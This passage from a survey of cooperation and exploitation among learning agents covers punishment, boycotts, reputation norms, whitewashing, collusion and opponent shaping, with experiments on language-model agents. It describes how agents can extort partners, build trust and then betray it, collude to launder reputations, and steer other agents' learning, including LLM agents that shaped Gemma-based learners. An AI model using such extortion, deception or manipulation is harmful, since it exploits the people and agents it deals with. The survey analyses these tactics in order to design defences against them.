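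The agent then gets an internal reward of $\alpha$ for punishing when its classifier predicts punishment, and a penalty of $\beta$ for punishing when the classifier doesn't. If the agent doesn't punish, it gets neither. In the main experiments, $\beta$ was twice $\alpha$. The internal reward gives agents an immediate reason to punish, so they don't need to wait for the offender to reform.

One test game was Allelopathic Harvest, in which sixteen agents can replant berries in three colours. Each colour grows faster the more of it there is, so everyone gains if the group settles on one, but half the agents prefer red and half prefer green. Agents would also rather eat than plant. The other game was a version of Cleanup with two kinds of pollution, in which the group does best by cleaning only one kind. In both games, an agent's colour showed its most recent work and could turn grey after the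 agent ate, which made free-riders easy to spot.

Agents punished each other by firing a beam. The first hit froze the target for 25 steps and marked it. A second hit while the mark lasted removed the target for 25 steps and reduced its reward by 10.

Groups with the classifier coordinated better and earned more than ordinary actor-critic learners, even after counting the losses from punishment. They punished about as often in Allelopathic Harvest and more often in Cleanup, so the gains came from a change in whom they punished.

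Vinitsky and colleagues then removed parts of the design in Cleanup. Agents that learned only from punishments they had observed directly still did better than ordinary learners, but not as well as agents with the public record. When the classifiers kept learning throughout training instead of stopping after 50 million steps, returns rose early and then fell. One possible reason is that once an offence becomes rare, the classifier stops getting examples of it and no longer classifies it as an offence. Another is that some cooperators are still hit by accident, and the classifier learns to recommend punishing cooperators more often.

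The method strengthens whatever pattern of punishment appears early on, good or bad. Some groups settled on blue berries, which no agent preferred. An exploiter that repeatedly punished cooperators while the classifiers were still learning might therefore teach the group to do the same, and stopping the classifiers' training would then preserve that pattern. The experiments did not include such an exploiter.

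### Boycotting rule-breakers

Agents can also punish without a special action, by competing for whatever the offender wants. In *A Regulation Enforcement Solution for Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning* (Sun, Chang and colleagues, 2019), a detector flags agents that break a rule, and the compliant agents then learn from a modified reward:

$$R'_i = R_i - B\,\bar R_{\text{flagged}}$$

Here $\bar R_{\text{flagged}}$ is the average reward that agent $i$ sees the flagged agents collect, and $B$ sets the strength of the boycott.

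Four compliant agents and one violator gathered apples on a grid. In one experiment, the rule was to take at most three apples at a time. In the other, agents had to train on a reward that discouraged taking many apples in quick succession, and the violator could gather twice as fast. The table gives the average number of apples per agent in each episode.

| Boycott strength $B$ | Apple limit: compliant | Apple limit: violator | Greed rule: compliant | Greed rule: violator |
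|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 976.0 | 1063.3 | 795.5 | 1110.0 |
| 0.5 | 963.8 | 1013.9 | 791.2 | 1045.0 |
| 1 | 949.5 | 891.7 | 777.8 | 969.0 |
| 1.5 | 948.6 | 871.7 | 762.2 | 869.6 |
| 2 | 909.9 | 818.0 | 703.1 | 859.6 |
| If the violator complied | 984.7 | 984.7 | 796.2 | 887.2 |

Agents stopped gaining from breaking the rule when the boycott strength reached 1 in the first experiment and 1.5 in the second. At those strengths, the boycott lost each compliant agent about 27 apples and the violator about 172 in the first experiment, and about 33 and 240 in the second. Under the greed rule, raising the strength from 1.5 to 2 hurt compliant agents more than the violator. Each compliant agent lost another 59 apples, while the violator lost only 10 more.

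Sun and colleagues also let two agents choose whether to comply while eight others always did, with $B$ set to 2. A lone violator got 481.0, compared with 728.1 for complying. But if the other agent also broke the rule, a violator got 677.8, about 5 less than it would have got by complying. A second violator therefore removed most of the penalty, perhaps because the boycotters had to divide their efforts. All the experiments assumed that at least 80% of agents complied.

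The boycott also has a free-rider problem, because an otherwise compliant agent could ignore the flag, keep more apples and leave the boycott to the others. The method works only if the builders of most agents agree to use the modified reward.

### Supporting punishers and the effect on total reward

Another remedy for free-riding is to punish agents that fail to punish, but then someone must punish those who fail to do that, and so on without end. Dasgupta and Musolesi describe a way to limit this, in which agents pay into a common fund for fines before play begins. Agents that haven't paid can then be identified even if nobody has defected yet.

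A central punisher avoids the problem by taking the decision away from individual agents. Long (2019), in *Escaping the State of Nature*, took this idea from Thomas Hobbes. His Q-learners take account of one another's learning and vote by majority to set up a "Sovereign" that changes their rewards, and he reports that they learned to cooperate. *Formal Mechanisms for Market Stability in Self-Interested Agent Societies* (2026) adapts a scheme for markets of language-model agents in which a monitor watches for violations and a controller imposes increasingly severe penalties. Like a contract, both approaches need a trusted enforcer.

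An institution can also leave punishment to the agents and reimburse those who carry it out. Nguyen and colleagues simulated 10,000 agents on a grid, each of which tended to copy neighbours that earned more. The population began with equal numbers of cooperators, defectors, punishers and rewarders, who pay to reward cooperators. Cooperation increased most when the institution paid the punishers, or both punishers and rewarders. Paying plain cooperators produced no more cooperation than having no institution.

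Reimbursement could not make up for weak penalties. With a punishment cost of 0.6 and a loss of 0.4 or 1, cooperation fell almost to zero no matter which groups the institution paid. Defecting against a cooperator gains 2 in this game, so a loss of 1 would not deter defection even if punishment were certain. With a loss of 3, cooperation improved markedly when the institution paid punishers.

Punishment produced the most cooperation in the model, but rewards produced more total welfare, which Nguyen and colleagues define as everyone's payoffs minus the institution's spending. A reward increases welfare if the recipient gains more than the giver loses. Punishment always reduces welfare directly, because the punisher and the target both lose and nobody gains. In the prisoner's dilemma used earlier, a punishment that lowers the punisher's payoff by 1 and the target's by 3 reduces welfare by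 4. Turning one defection into cooperation raises the pair's total payoff by only 1, so the punishment has to prevent more than four defections to increase welfare. Punishment reduces welfare least when the threat is so credible that agents rarely need to carry it out.

### How punishment can go wrong

An agent that can punish can also extort. Suppose A can reduce B's reward by 3 by giving up 1 of its own, and does so whenever B fails to give it 2. B does better by giving in, and a selfish learner would probably discover this. Once B gives in reliably, A loses almost nothing by maintaining the threat. If B never gives in, A loses 1 each time it punishes and gains nothing, so it has reason to stop. But an agent that resists extortion by ignoring all punishment also ignores punishment it deserves.

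Extortion is easy to miss in a test that compares an agent's return with the return it can guarantee itself, because adding punishment to a game lowers that guarantee. In the prisoner's dilemma, the guaranteed value falls from −2 to −5 per round if the partner can always take 3. If A and B cooperate and B gives up 2 to extortion, B ends up with −3, which looks safe because it is above −5. Testers should therefore calculate the guaranteed value with punishment switched off. B's return is then 1 per round below the baseline of −2.

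Feuds can start when agents treat punishment as an offence and punish it in turn. If two defectors punish each other every round, again losing 1 for punishing and 3 for being punished, each gets −6 instead of −2. A feud between tit-for-tat players is much less harmful, because they can do no worse than mutual defection. Dasgupta and Musolesi's agents could not punish each other for punishing, because their punishment networks saw only the moves in the dilemma, so the study does not show how often learners would fall into feuds.

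Mistaken identity weakens deterrence as well as harming the innocent. If others punish a cooperating agent with probability $f$, the condition for deterrence becomes

$$(d - f)\,L > G$$

If an agent loses 3 when punished and gains 1 by defecting, punishing 60% of defectors is enough to deter defection, provided no cooperators are punished. If 30% of cooperators are also punished, defecting raises an agent's expected loss from punishment by only 0.9, which is less than the gain of 1, so it is worthwhile again. Harsher punishment could restore deterrence but would also increase the harm from each mistake.

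A simple rule can identify the wrong agent even when its record of every move is correct. Under Dasgupta and Musolesi's bounty, an agent that defected only in response to its partner's defection was as profitable a target as the original exploiter. Sun and colleagues could detect violations of the apple limit perfectly with a rule-based detector, but they needed a trained network for the greed rule and leave open the effect of its errors. They trained the network on agents already known to comply or violate, so an exploiter that keeps learning might change its behaviour until the network no longer detects it.

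### Sanctions among language-model agents

Language models can decide whether to punish without first learning from rewards in the game. *Corrupted by Reasoning* (Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues, 2025) had groups of seven language models play a public goods game for 15 rounds. Each round, an agent received 20 tokens and chose how many to contribute. The game multiplied contributions by 1.6 and shared them equally. Agents could join an institution whose members received another 20 tokens to reward or punish one another. Each token spent could give a member 1 token or take away 3.

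If all seven joined, an agent would gain about 15.4 tokens by contributing nothing instead of everything. Deterring this takes six punishment tokens, or one from each of the other members. If one member did not punish and nobody made up the difference, the punishment would fall just short.

The table compares several models from 2024 and early 2025 with people in an earlier experiment. Free-riders are agents that contributed at most 5 tokens.

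| Group | Average contribution | Punishment per unit of reward | Free-riders | Payoff per round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 18.3 | 1.66 | – | – |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 18.71 | 0.06 | 0% | 46.83 |
| GPT-4o | 13.71 | 0.00 | 0% | 48.07 |
| o3-mini, medium reasoning | 11.07 | 0.71 | 0% | 41.47 |
| o3-mini, high reasoning | 12.57 | 0.88 | 30% | 36.95 |
| o1-mini | 5.39 | 0.60 | 69% | 39.83 |

The most cooperative models mainly rewarded one another, whereas people punished more than they rewarded. The reasoning models contributed less and relied more on punishment. Payoffs suggest that punishment used up more than half of what the medium-reasoning o3-mini agents gained by contributing. Everyone would get 40 if nobody contributed, and each contributed token adds 0.6 to the group's total. These agents, which always joined the institution, should therefore have averaged about 46.6. They averaged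 less, and punishment must account for the shortfall because rewards only move tokens between agents.

Language models may keep contributing without sanctions, so high contributions do not show that sanctions work. People's contributions usually decline over repeated rounds. In *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (Teo, 2026), contributions stayed flat or rose for Qwen 2.5 models of every size tested. In *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions* (2026), only one of twelve models reproduced the human decline. A useful test of sanctions therefore needs to include the same agents playing the same game without punishment.

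*Evolution of Cooperation in LLM-Agent Societies* (2025) assigned agents strategies for cooperating and punishing, and found that the outcome depended on how severe the punishment was. Defectors took over the population by the second iteration when the language model set the penalties, but cooperation spread when the experimenters set higher ones.

Language models may also fail to propose punishing one another. In *Internal vs. External* (2026), agents deliberated about rules for their group in 30 runs across three environments. They often proposed penalties for the system to administer, but never a rule for agents to punish one another at a loss to themselves. An evolutionary search over rules did find one.

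Language-model agents may punish partly because of how it looks to others. *Validating Generative Agent-Based Models of Social Norm Enforcement* (2025) simulated third-party punishment as a signal that the punisher is trustworthy. Punishment rates fell by 16% when agents made their decisions in private.

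## Using reputation to avoid exploiters

Tit-for-tat learns what a new partner is like only by cooperating with it first, so in the prisoner's dilemma used so far, its payoff against each defector is 1 lower than if it had defected too. In a population of 500, an exploiter that never met the same agent twice could exploit all 499 others this way. With a shared record of conduct, the remaining agents would know about the exploiter after its first victim. Game theorists call cooperation that depends on such records indirect reciprocity. An agent treats a partner according to how the partner has treated others, even if the two will never meet again.

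### How a social norm assigns reputation

In the simplest models, every agent's reputation is either good or bad. After each encounter, an observer updates it using a social norm, a rule based on the agent's action and its partner's reputation. There are four combinations of action and reputation, so four bits can describe a norm, with 1 for good and 0 for bad. The table lists five of the 16 possible norms, with the digits of each code in the same order as the columns.

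| Norm | Defects against a bad partner | Defects against a good partner | Cooperates with a bad partner | Cooperates with a good partner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stern judging (1001) | Good | Bad | Bad | Good |
| Simple standing (1011) | Good | Bad | Good | Good |
| Image scoring (0011) | Bad | Bad | Good | Good |
| Shunning (0001) | Bad | Bad | Bad | Good |
| All bad (0000) | Bad | Bad | Bad | Bad |

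Image scoring bases an agent's reputation only on whether it cooperated. Under stern judging, the agent's reputation also depends on its partner's, so an agent can refuse to help a known exploiter and stay in good standing.

The next table follows four agents, A to D, that cooperate only with partners that have a good reputation, and an exploiter, X, that always defects. All five start with a good reputation.

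| Round | Pair | Stern judging | Image scoring |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | X and A | A cooperates and stays good. X defects and becomes bad. | The same |
| 2 | X and B | B refuses to cooperate and stays good. X stays bad. | B refuses and becomes bad. X stays bad. |
| 3 | B and C | Both cooperate and stay good. | C refuses and becomes bad. B cooperates and becomes good. |
| 4 | C and D | Both cooperate and stay good. | D refuses and becomes bad. C cooperates and becomes good. |

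Under image scoring, B's justified refusal sets off a chain of further refusals among honest agents. B also ends up worse off than if it had cooperated with the exploiter, X. By refusing, B gets −2 instead of −3 in that round, but −3 instead of −1 in the next. Tit-for-tat players in the partner-choice experiment described earlier had a similar problem after retaliating.

### When a good reputation is worth having

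Suppose cooperating lowers an agent's reward by $c$ and raises its partner's by $b$, and that a share $x$ of the population cooperates only with partners in good standing. The rest ignore reputation. Under stern judging, an agent's reputation depends only on its latest encounter. If it cooperates with a good partner instead of defecting, it loses $c$ now and gains $b$ in the next round with probability $x$. Cooperating is therefore worthwhile if

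$$\gamma x b > c$$

where $\gamma$ is the discount factor. With a single lasting partner, the partner's reciprocity $r$ had to exceed $c/b$. Here the share of agents that act on reputation plays the same role. In the prisoner's dilemma used so far, $b$ is $2c$, so more than half the population must do so.

Image scoring fails because the condition for helping is the same when the partner is bad. Refusing to help saves $c$ but loses $\gamma x b$ in the next round, so whenever reputation is valuable enough to make agents cooperate, it also makes them help exploiters. Simple standing avoids this by letting an agent keep its good reputation whether or not it helps a bad partner. Under shunning, an agent that meets a bad partner gets a bad reputation whatever it does.

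### Why Q-learners often ignore reputation

Even with a good norm, always defecting remains an equilibrium, because a good reputation is useless if nobody acts on it. *Cooperation and Reputation Dynamics with Reinforcement Learning* (Anastassacos, García and colleagues, 2021) tested whether learners would find the better equilibrium. Ten Q-learners played a prisoner's dilemma for 10,000 episodes, each with 200 random encounters. A central observer labelled the agents using stern judging, flipping one label in a thousand by mistake, and every agent could see its partner's label.

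The learners averaged only about 40% cooperation over 20 runs when $b$ was ten times $c$. When $b$ was five times $c$, stern judging worked barely better than the norm that labels everyone bad. Evolutionary models, in which agents copy successful ones, predict about 70% cooperation in that case.

Anastassacos and colleagues then replaced some of the learners with fixed agents that cooperated only with partners in good standing. With $b = 5c$, the population shifted to reliable cooperation once 20% of the agents were fixed, and the remaining learners adopted the same rule. The condition above predicts this threshold, since $x$ must exceed about 0.202 with their discount factor of 0.99. In a population of ten, a learner meets a fixed agent in 22% of its encounters if two agents are fixed, but in only 11% if one is.

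Another remedy was to mix each agent's reward with what its policy would earn against a copy of itself. This "introspection" raised cooperation to at most 75%, although almost 90% of agents made their behaviour depend on reputation. Some cooperated with partners labelled good and others with partners labelled bad, because the labels have no built-in meaning in the game. Adding 5% fixed agents gave the labels a shared meaning and raised cooperation to at least 90%. The paper is inconsistent about the mixing weight, $\alpha$, which multiplies the game reward in the formula but is described in the text as giving full introspection at $\alpha = 1$, so anyone repeating the experiment would need to check which is meant.

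*Reputation As a New Route to Cooperation in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Chiva Gil, 2026) reports more encouraging, though preliminary, results from a doctoral project. Without fixed agents, 500 Q-learners came to cooperate under the stern judging and simple standing norms, but collapsed into mutual defection under image scoring, shunning and all bad. A central system again assigned the reputations, and each agent saw both its own and its partner's.

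Under the two successful norms, learners that acted on reputation at first competed with defectors. Once enough learners used reputation, the population moved quickly to cooperation. Stern judging required fewer of these learners than simple standing. Cooperation was also more likely with noisier updates and with learning rates that varied with how often an agent had tried an action in a given situation.

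Chiva Gil also considers the contents of the agent's state crucial. Q-learning credits an action with future rewards through the state that follows it. The learners in the 2021 experiment distinguished states by the partner's reputation, and the next partner's reputation does not depend on the agent's last action. A builder should also include the agent's own reputation in the state, so that the agent can discover that a good reputation leads to better treatment.

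### Learning whom to call good

A central observer with a well-chosen norm may not be available. Anastassacos and colleagues therefore had a randomly chosen third agent judge each encounter, with every agent learning its own norm and receiving no reward for judging accurately. Without help, the population learned to defect, so the labels carried no useful information. With half the agents fixed, the learners reached only 30% cooperation. Adding introspection raised this to 80%, but few builders could expect to control half of a population.

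These agents settled on image scoring in about 75% of cases. The paper describes the combination of image scoring and cooperating only with good partners as stable, but by the calculation above, a selfish agent would do better to help bad partners too. The fixed agents and introspective rewards may have sustained the combination. Chiva Gil's learners had neither, and image scoring failed among them, which is consistent with this explanation.

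Learning with Reputation Reward (LR2), which Ren, Yao and colleagues (2025) introduced in *Bottom-Up Reputation Promotes Cooperation with Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, needs neither a central judge nor a given norm. Agents occupy a grid and play with their four neighbours. Each learns one policy for cooperating or defecting and another for rating its neighbours. It sees its own reputation and its neighbours' reputations, which range from 0 to 1 and follow a running average of the ratings. An agent with reputation $P$ learns from

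$$r = \beta\, r^{\text{env}} + (1-\beta)\,P\, r^{\text{env}}$$

where $r^{\text{env}}$ is its reward from the game and $\beta$ sets how much of that reward is independent of reputation. The rating policy learns as LIO's incentive function does, from the rater's own return after its neighbours have updated their behaviour.

Ren and colleagues report that LR2 promoted cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma and two related games, partly because cooperators formed clusters. Neighbours sometimes rated the same agent differently, which could help or hinder cooperation depending on how strong the dilemma was.

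The method has two weaknesses as a defence against exploitation. An exploiter can set $\beta$ to 1 and learn from its game reward alone, so a bad reputation affects it only if its neighbours stop cooperating. Ratings also act like rewards that the sender can give at no loss to itself. An agent could rate its neighbours highly for cooperating with it while it defects against them, just as a LIO agent can reward cooperation without returning it.

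The effect of the reward formula also depends on where zero lies. With $\beta = 0.5$, a reputation of 0 halves a reward of 1.5 to 0.75, which discourages defection if cooperating earns 1. But it also halves losses, so a bad reputation would be an advantage in the prisoner's dilemma used so far, where no reward is above zero. A builder would first have to shift the rewards so that the outcomes to be penalized are positive.

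### Reputation in Cleanup

Judging an agent is harder when cooperation takes many steps. *A multi-agent reinforcement learning model of reputation and cooperation in human groups* (McKee, Hughes and colleagues, 2021) studies this problem in the game Cleanup, with groups of five agents and groups of five people. *Modeling human reputation-seeking behavior in a spatio-temporally complex public good provision game* (Hughes, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) is a later account of the same experiment.

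In the identifiable condition, each player had its own colour, and everyone could see how much each player had recently cleaned. In the anonymous condition, all the other players looked alike and their contributions were hidden. The people saw only their own recent contribution, while the agents received corrupted data in place of the group's record. Each agent's reward included the penalty

$$-\alpha \max(\bar c - c_{\text{self}},\, 0) \;-\; \beta \max(c_{\text{self}} - \bar c,\, 0)$$

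where $c_{\text{self}}$ is how much it has cleaned and $\bar c$ is the group average. The weight $\alpha$ was between 2.4 and 3.0 and $\beta$ between 0.16 and 0.20, so falling behind the group mattered about 15 times as much as doing more than one's share.

McKee and colleagues trained 120 agents for each condition and tested them in 24 groups over seven episodes. They also recruited 120 people, who played seven episodes in each condition. Both agents and people cleaned and earned more when identifiable ($p < 0.0001$ for each comparison). They also took turns cleaning instead of dividing the river into territories, and groups that did this more tended to earn more.

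Anonymity therefore seriously weakens cooperation in this game, but the experiment did not test a defence against exploiters. The agents had a built-in penalty tied to their own reputation, but no rule for refusing to clean for a free-rider. Suppose four agents each clean 10 units of waste and a fifth cleans none, so the average is 8. With middling weights, the free-rider gets a penalty of 21.6 and each cleaner gets one of 0.36. A free-rider built without the reputation penalty gets none, and the cleaners have little incentive to stop cleaning.

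The human results also do not identify the mechanism. Players could give up 4 points to fine someone else 40, and a visible record may have helped them choose whom to fine. Hughes and colleagues do not claim that reputation necessarily explains people's cooperation. They also acknowledge that they had to specify in advance that cleaning was the behaviour their agents should value.

### Accepting payments only from reliable givers

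Reputation could also help a recipient decide whose payments to accept. Chelărescu listed this among research directions in his 2021 review but did not specify a rule. The reject action in his thesis took no account of the giver's past conduct. He also noted in the thesis that existing work on trust and reputation had not addressed exploitation through incentives.

Under such a rule, the payment system or a third party could record after each episode what the giver paid for the work it received. Before the next episode, a recipient looks up the giver's record. If the record is below a threshold, the recipient ignores the giver's payments when it learns. It also refuses to do the work, since refusing only the payment would let the giver have the work for free.

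The record needs its own norm, which should mark a giver good when it pays at least the opportunity cost of completed work and bad when it pays less. If the recipient did no work, the giver's record stays the same, so it can stop paying a shirker without harming its reputation. Counting payments instead would give a perfect record to PIMbot's manipulator, which paid every agent 50 per step regardless of what the agent did. It would also clear the giver in one-sided Escape Room, which kept paying too little for each lever pull.

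The following calculation, which is not an experimental result, shows when such a record would deter a giver from withdrawing payment. Suppose the door in Escape Room is worth 10 and the giver pays 1.5 per episode. If it stops paying and the recipient works unpaid for another 200 episodes, the giver saves 300. If every recipient then refuses to work for it, it loses its net gain of 8.5 per episode, so withdrawal is unprofitable once the boycott lasts more than 35 episodes. If the door is worth only 1.1 and the payment is 1.05, the giver saves 210 but then loses 0.05 per episode, so the boycott would have to last 4,200 episodes to cancel the saving. Reputation is therefore a strong deterrent only when the giver has a lot to gain from future cooperation.

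A recipient would not learn this rule just from having access to the record. As with the plain reject action, refusing a payment never raises the recipient's return in the current episode, even if the giver has cheated others. A designer would have to set the threshold directly or train the recipient on returns over many episodes and several givers.

The recipient could also use the record to decide how much of each payment to count. *Emergence of cooperation* (2026) similarly uses reputation to control how much weight learners give to different sources of information. In Escape Room, the giver's reputation could replace the fixed discount described earlier. A giver with a reputation of 0.5 or below could then not get the lever pulled, because LIO's maximum payment is 2. A giver with a reputation somewhat above 0.5 could still get it pulled, but would have to pay more to make up for the risk.

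### Building trust and then betraying it

An exploiter can behave well until others trust it. Chelărescu warns that an agent could feign cooperation to do more damage later. A co-learning agent can cause the same problem without planning to deceive, because its policy may change after it has earned a good reputation.

A record that changes slowly gives an exploiter more time before its reputation falls, as CCC's long averages did. Under stern judging, an exploiter loses its good reputation immediately but can regain it just as quickly. In the prisoner's dilemma, it could defect against a good partner for a payoff of 0, then restore its reputation by cooperating with a partner that refuses to cooperate with it, for −3. This averages −1.5 per round, less than the −1 from steady cooperation, so quick forgiveness does no harm when all encounters have equal stakes. But if one encounter has payoffs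 ten times as large, defecting in it gains 10 compared with cooperating, while restoring the reputation in an ordinary encounter loses only 2. An agent can protect itself by making the record count large betrayals more heavily, or by refusing any deal in which its partner could gain more from cheating than the partner's reputation is worth.

A recipient can also watch for unexpected behaviour from its partner. *Mitigating Deception in a Cognitive Hierarchy with Off-Policy Counterfactual Anomaly Detection* (2024) tests this idea in a repeated ultimatum game. The receiver cannot model how the sender reasons about it, which would normally leave it open to exploitation, but it can detect deception by comparing the sender's behaviour with what it expects. A similar check on payments might detect a sudden drop well before the giver's average looked bad.

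Another approach is to test an agent repeatedly and classify it by its behaviour. Chelărescu objects that this means deliberately tempting agents to cheat. It also assumes that an agent that has cheated once will always cheat, which is doubtful if the agent is still learning.

### Returning under a new identity

An exploiter can discard a bad reputation by returning under a new name, which researchers call whitewashing. If newcomers start with a good reputation, an exploiter that changes its name after every encounter can get 0, the payoff for defecting against a cooperator, in every round of the prisoner's dilemma.

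Starting newcomers with a bad reputation removes this advantage. Under stern judging, a newcomer must first cooperate with a good partner that refuses to cooperate in return, which gives the newcomer −3. An exploiter that changes its name after each betrayal then averages −1.5 per round, the same as when it repairs its old reputation. However, every honest newcomer also gets −3 instead of −1 in its first round. This loss is small for an agent that stays for thousands of rounds but substantial for one that stays for ten.

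Alternatively, the operator can charge for new identities or require a deposit. The amount must exceed what an exploiter can gain before others recognise it. That gain is 1 in the prisoner's dilemma but 300 in the Escape Room example above. If the operator can reliably link each agent to its owner, honest newcomers need not pay, but the agents must then trust the operator to make those links correctly.

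### False reports and collusion

Reputation systems also depend on honest judges. Suppose a single judge labels each encounter and a fraction $f$ of judges always report the opposite of what the norm requires. Cooperating with a good partner then leads to a good label with probability $1-f$, and defecting with probability $f$. The condition for cooperation becomes

$$(1-2f)\,\gamma x b > c$$

If everyone acts on reputation and $\gamma$ is close to 1, cooperation survives when up to about 40% of reports are false if $b = 5c$, but only up to about 25% if $b = 2c$. If a quarter of judges lie, the majority verdict of three independent judges is wrong only about 16% of the time, which is low enough for cooperation in both cases. This protection weakens if the liars coordinate or one agent controls several judges.

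A payment log kept by the channel is safer than relying on the recipient's reports, because the recipient could threaten a giver with a false complaint. The log can show how much was paid but not whether the recipient did the work, so in Cleanup, for example, the system would also need to record how much waste the recipient removed.

When agents share reputations through gossip, false reports can also spread. Chiva Gil plans to study whether cooperation can survive when this information is noisy, subjective or dishonest. Language-model agents may be especially relevant here because they can make promises and accusations in ordinary language. *The Structure of Deception* (Shi, 2026) examines how such agents lie, break promises and exploit trust. A system that records promises and actions could at least detect broken promises without relying on any agent's report.

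Colluding agents may not need to lie. Under stern judging, defecting against a bad partner earns a good reputation, so two exploiters with bad reputations can both recover by defecting against each other. Under image scoring, they can do so by cooperating with each other. Random pairing makes this difficult, since an agent in a population of 500 meets a given accomplice about once in 499 encounters. If agents can choose their partners, a system could limit how much repeated encounters between the same two agents count towards their reputations, or require good conduct towards many different partners. Neither measure works if one owner can easily create many identities that vouch for one another, so protection against collusion also depends on controlling the creation of new identities.

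Chelărescu cites research showing that, in a carefully designed game, one player can sometimes ensure that the others earn the most only if everyone cooperates. He suggests that this could discourage colluding alliances.

A population can also treat some members worse than others even when no reports are false. In *Learning Fair Cooperation in Mixed-Motive Games with Indirect Reciprocity*, Smit and Santos (2024) gave learners a fixed norm and let them see each agent's group and reputation. Inequality could then emerge even though agents cooperated. Average cooperation would not reveal this, so a tester should compare returns across groups for agents with equally good records.

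## Resisting agents that steer one's learning

An exploiter can choose its ordinary moves in a game so that another agent's own updates lead to a policy that benefits the exploiter, without giving that agent rewards or breaking a promise. Researchers call this opponent shaping, a term that also covers the way agents in LIO influence others by giving them rewards. An agent that only follows its own rewards is easy to shape because its responses are predictable.

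### Looking one update ahead

Foerster and colleagues called their shaping method LOLA, for learning with opponent-learning awareness. Let $V^1(\theta^1, \theta^2)$ be agent 1's expected return when the two agents' policies have parameters $\theta^1$ and $\theta^2$. An ordinary learner, often called a naive learner, increases $V^1$ as if $\theta^2$ were fixed. A LOLA agent assumes that its partner is about to take a naive learning step of size $\eta$, and increases the return it will get after that step. Its update is approximately

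$$\theta^1 \leftarrow \theta^1 + \delta\,\nabla_{\theta^1} V^1 + \delta\eta\,\bigl(\nabla_{\theta^2} V^1\bigr)^{T}\,\nabla_{\theta^1}\nabla_{\theta^2} V^2$$

The term with $\delta$ alone is the naive update. In the shaping term, $\nabla_{\theta^2} V^1$ measures how a change in the partner's policy would affect agent 1, and $\nabla_{\theta^1}\nabla_{\theta^2} V^2$ measures how a change in agent 1's policy would change the partner's next update.

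In the prisoner's dilemma used so far, the shaping term is zero for agents that ignore earlier rounds, because defecting then earns the partner 1 more whatever agent 1 does. If agent 1 remembers the last round and has reciprocity $r$, each extra unit of cooperation changes the partner's return by about $2r - 1$. Agent 1 can therefore steer the partner's updates towards cooperation by raising $r$, which makes its policy more like tit-for-tat. In Foerster and colleagues' experiments with exact derivatives, pairs of LOLA agents averaged −1.06 per round and played tit-for-tat 81% of the time, compared with 21% for naive pairs.

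### Treating the partner's learning as one long game

LOLA considers only the partner's next update, so it cannot plan to build up cooperation over many updates and profit from it later. *Model-Free Opponent Shaping* (2022) introduced a method that can, called M-FOS. It treats a whole run of the partner's learning as one long game in which each episode is a single step. If the partner $j$ is a naive learner, its policy parameters change after episode $e$ by

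$$\phi_j^{e+1} = \phi_j^e + \alpha\,\nabla_{\phi_j^e} J_j^e$$

where $J_j^e$ is its return in that episode and $\alpha$ is its learning rate. The shaper $i$ trains to maximize its own total over all the episodes, $\bar J = \sum_e J_i^e$. It can accept low returns early on if the partner's later policies make up for them.

An M-FOS agent has an outer policy that chooses the parameters of an inner policy for each episode. It bases this choice on either all the agents' previous parameters or a record of past play, as *Analysing the Sample Complexity of Opponent Shaping* (2024) explains. Shaper, the method in *Scaling Opponent Shaping to High Dimensional Games* (2023), uses one recurrent network instead. Its memory carries over between episodes, so it can follow both the current game and how the partner gradually changes.

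*Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) stresses that M-FOS needs no access to the partner's learning rule, but the shaper must practise on many complete runs of a similar partner's learning. In *Leading the Pack* (2023), Souly, Willi and colleagues used runs of 1,000 episodes with 100 rounds each, and tried 100 candidate shapers before each update. That is at least 10 million rounds per update, which is easy in a simulated matrix game but impractical against a partner that the shaper meets only once.

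### Extortion in the repeated prisoner's dilemma

A shaper can also profit from a fixed policy that makes cooperation the partner's best choice but keeps most of the gain. William Press and Freeman Dyson showed in 2012 that the repeated prisoner's dilemma contains such strategies, which they called extortionate. If $s_X$ and $s_Y$ are the long-run average rewards of the extortioner and its partner, and $P$ is the reward for mutual defection, an extortionate strategy enforces

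$$s_X - P = \chi\,(s_Y - P), \qquad \chi > 1$$

whatever the partner does. The extortioner's gain over mutual defection is always $\chi$ times its partner's.

Suppose X cooperates with probability 0.8 after its partner cooperated, and never cooperates after its partner defected. If the partner cooperates in a share $y$ of rounds, X cooperates in $0.8y$ of them. Cooperating lowers an agent's own payoff by 1 and raises the other's by 2, so X gains $2y - 0.8y = 1.2y$ over mutual defection, and its partner gains $1.6y - y = 0.6y$. The extortion factor $\chi$, the ratio of X's gain to its partner's, is therefore 2.

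| Partner cooperates | X's average reward | Partner's average reward |
|---|---|---|
| Never | −2 | −2 |
| Half the time | −1.4 | −1.7 |
| Always | −0.8 | −1.4 |

A partner that follows its own rewards learns to cooperate in every round, although X defects in a fifth of them. The partner gets −1.4, which is more than the −2 from always defecting, so it is not exploited by the definition used here. But it gets only a third of the joint gain.

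X could demand more by cooperating less. As its probability of returning cooperation falls towards 1/2, its own reward rises towards −0.5 and its partner's falls towards −2. Below 1/2, cooperation no longer benefits the partner.

### What shapers take from naive learners

M-FOS averaged −0.51 per round against a naive learner, which averaged −2.14. M-FOS first played tit-for-tat until the learner was cooperative enough. The scores imply that the learner cooperated in about 95% of rounds overall and M-FOS in about 40%.

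No fixed extortionate strategy could have pushed the learner's reward below −2. M-FOS probably did so because the learner was slow to unlearn cooperation when M-FOS began to defect more.

A learner that responds better to the shaper's policy can still be exploited. *Model-Free Opponent Shaping* also tested M-FOS against a learner that could see its opponent's next policy and used a thousand gradient steps to calculate a near-best response. M-FOS extorted this learner too. Extortion relies on the partner finding its best response, because that response is to cooperate on bad terms.

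Language-model agents that learn from their interactions are also vulnerable. *Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents* (Garcia Segura, Hailes and Musolesi, 2025) trained pairs of agents built on Gemma 2 2B, a small open model. In each pair, the naive learner saw the rules and the last pair of moves, and updated after every episode of 20 rounds. The shaper also saw a running count of past outcomes, and updated only after five episodes, so it could learn how its moves affected the learner's updates. The table gives average rewards per round in games played after training.

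| Game | Two naive learners, each | Shaper | Learner facing the shaper |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | 1.00 | 3.96 | 0.10 |
| Matching pennies | about 0 | 0.99 | −0.99 |
| Chicken | 2.00 | 2.98 | 1.01 |
| Stag hunt | 1.30 | 3.96 | 3.96 |

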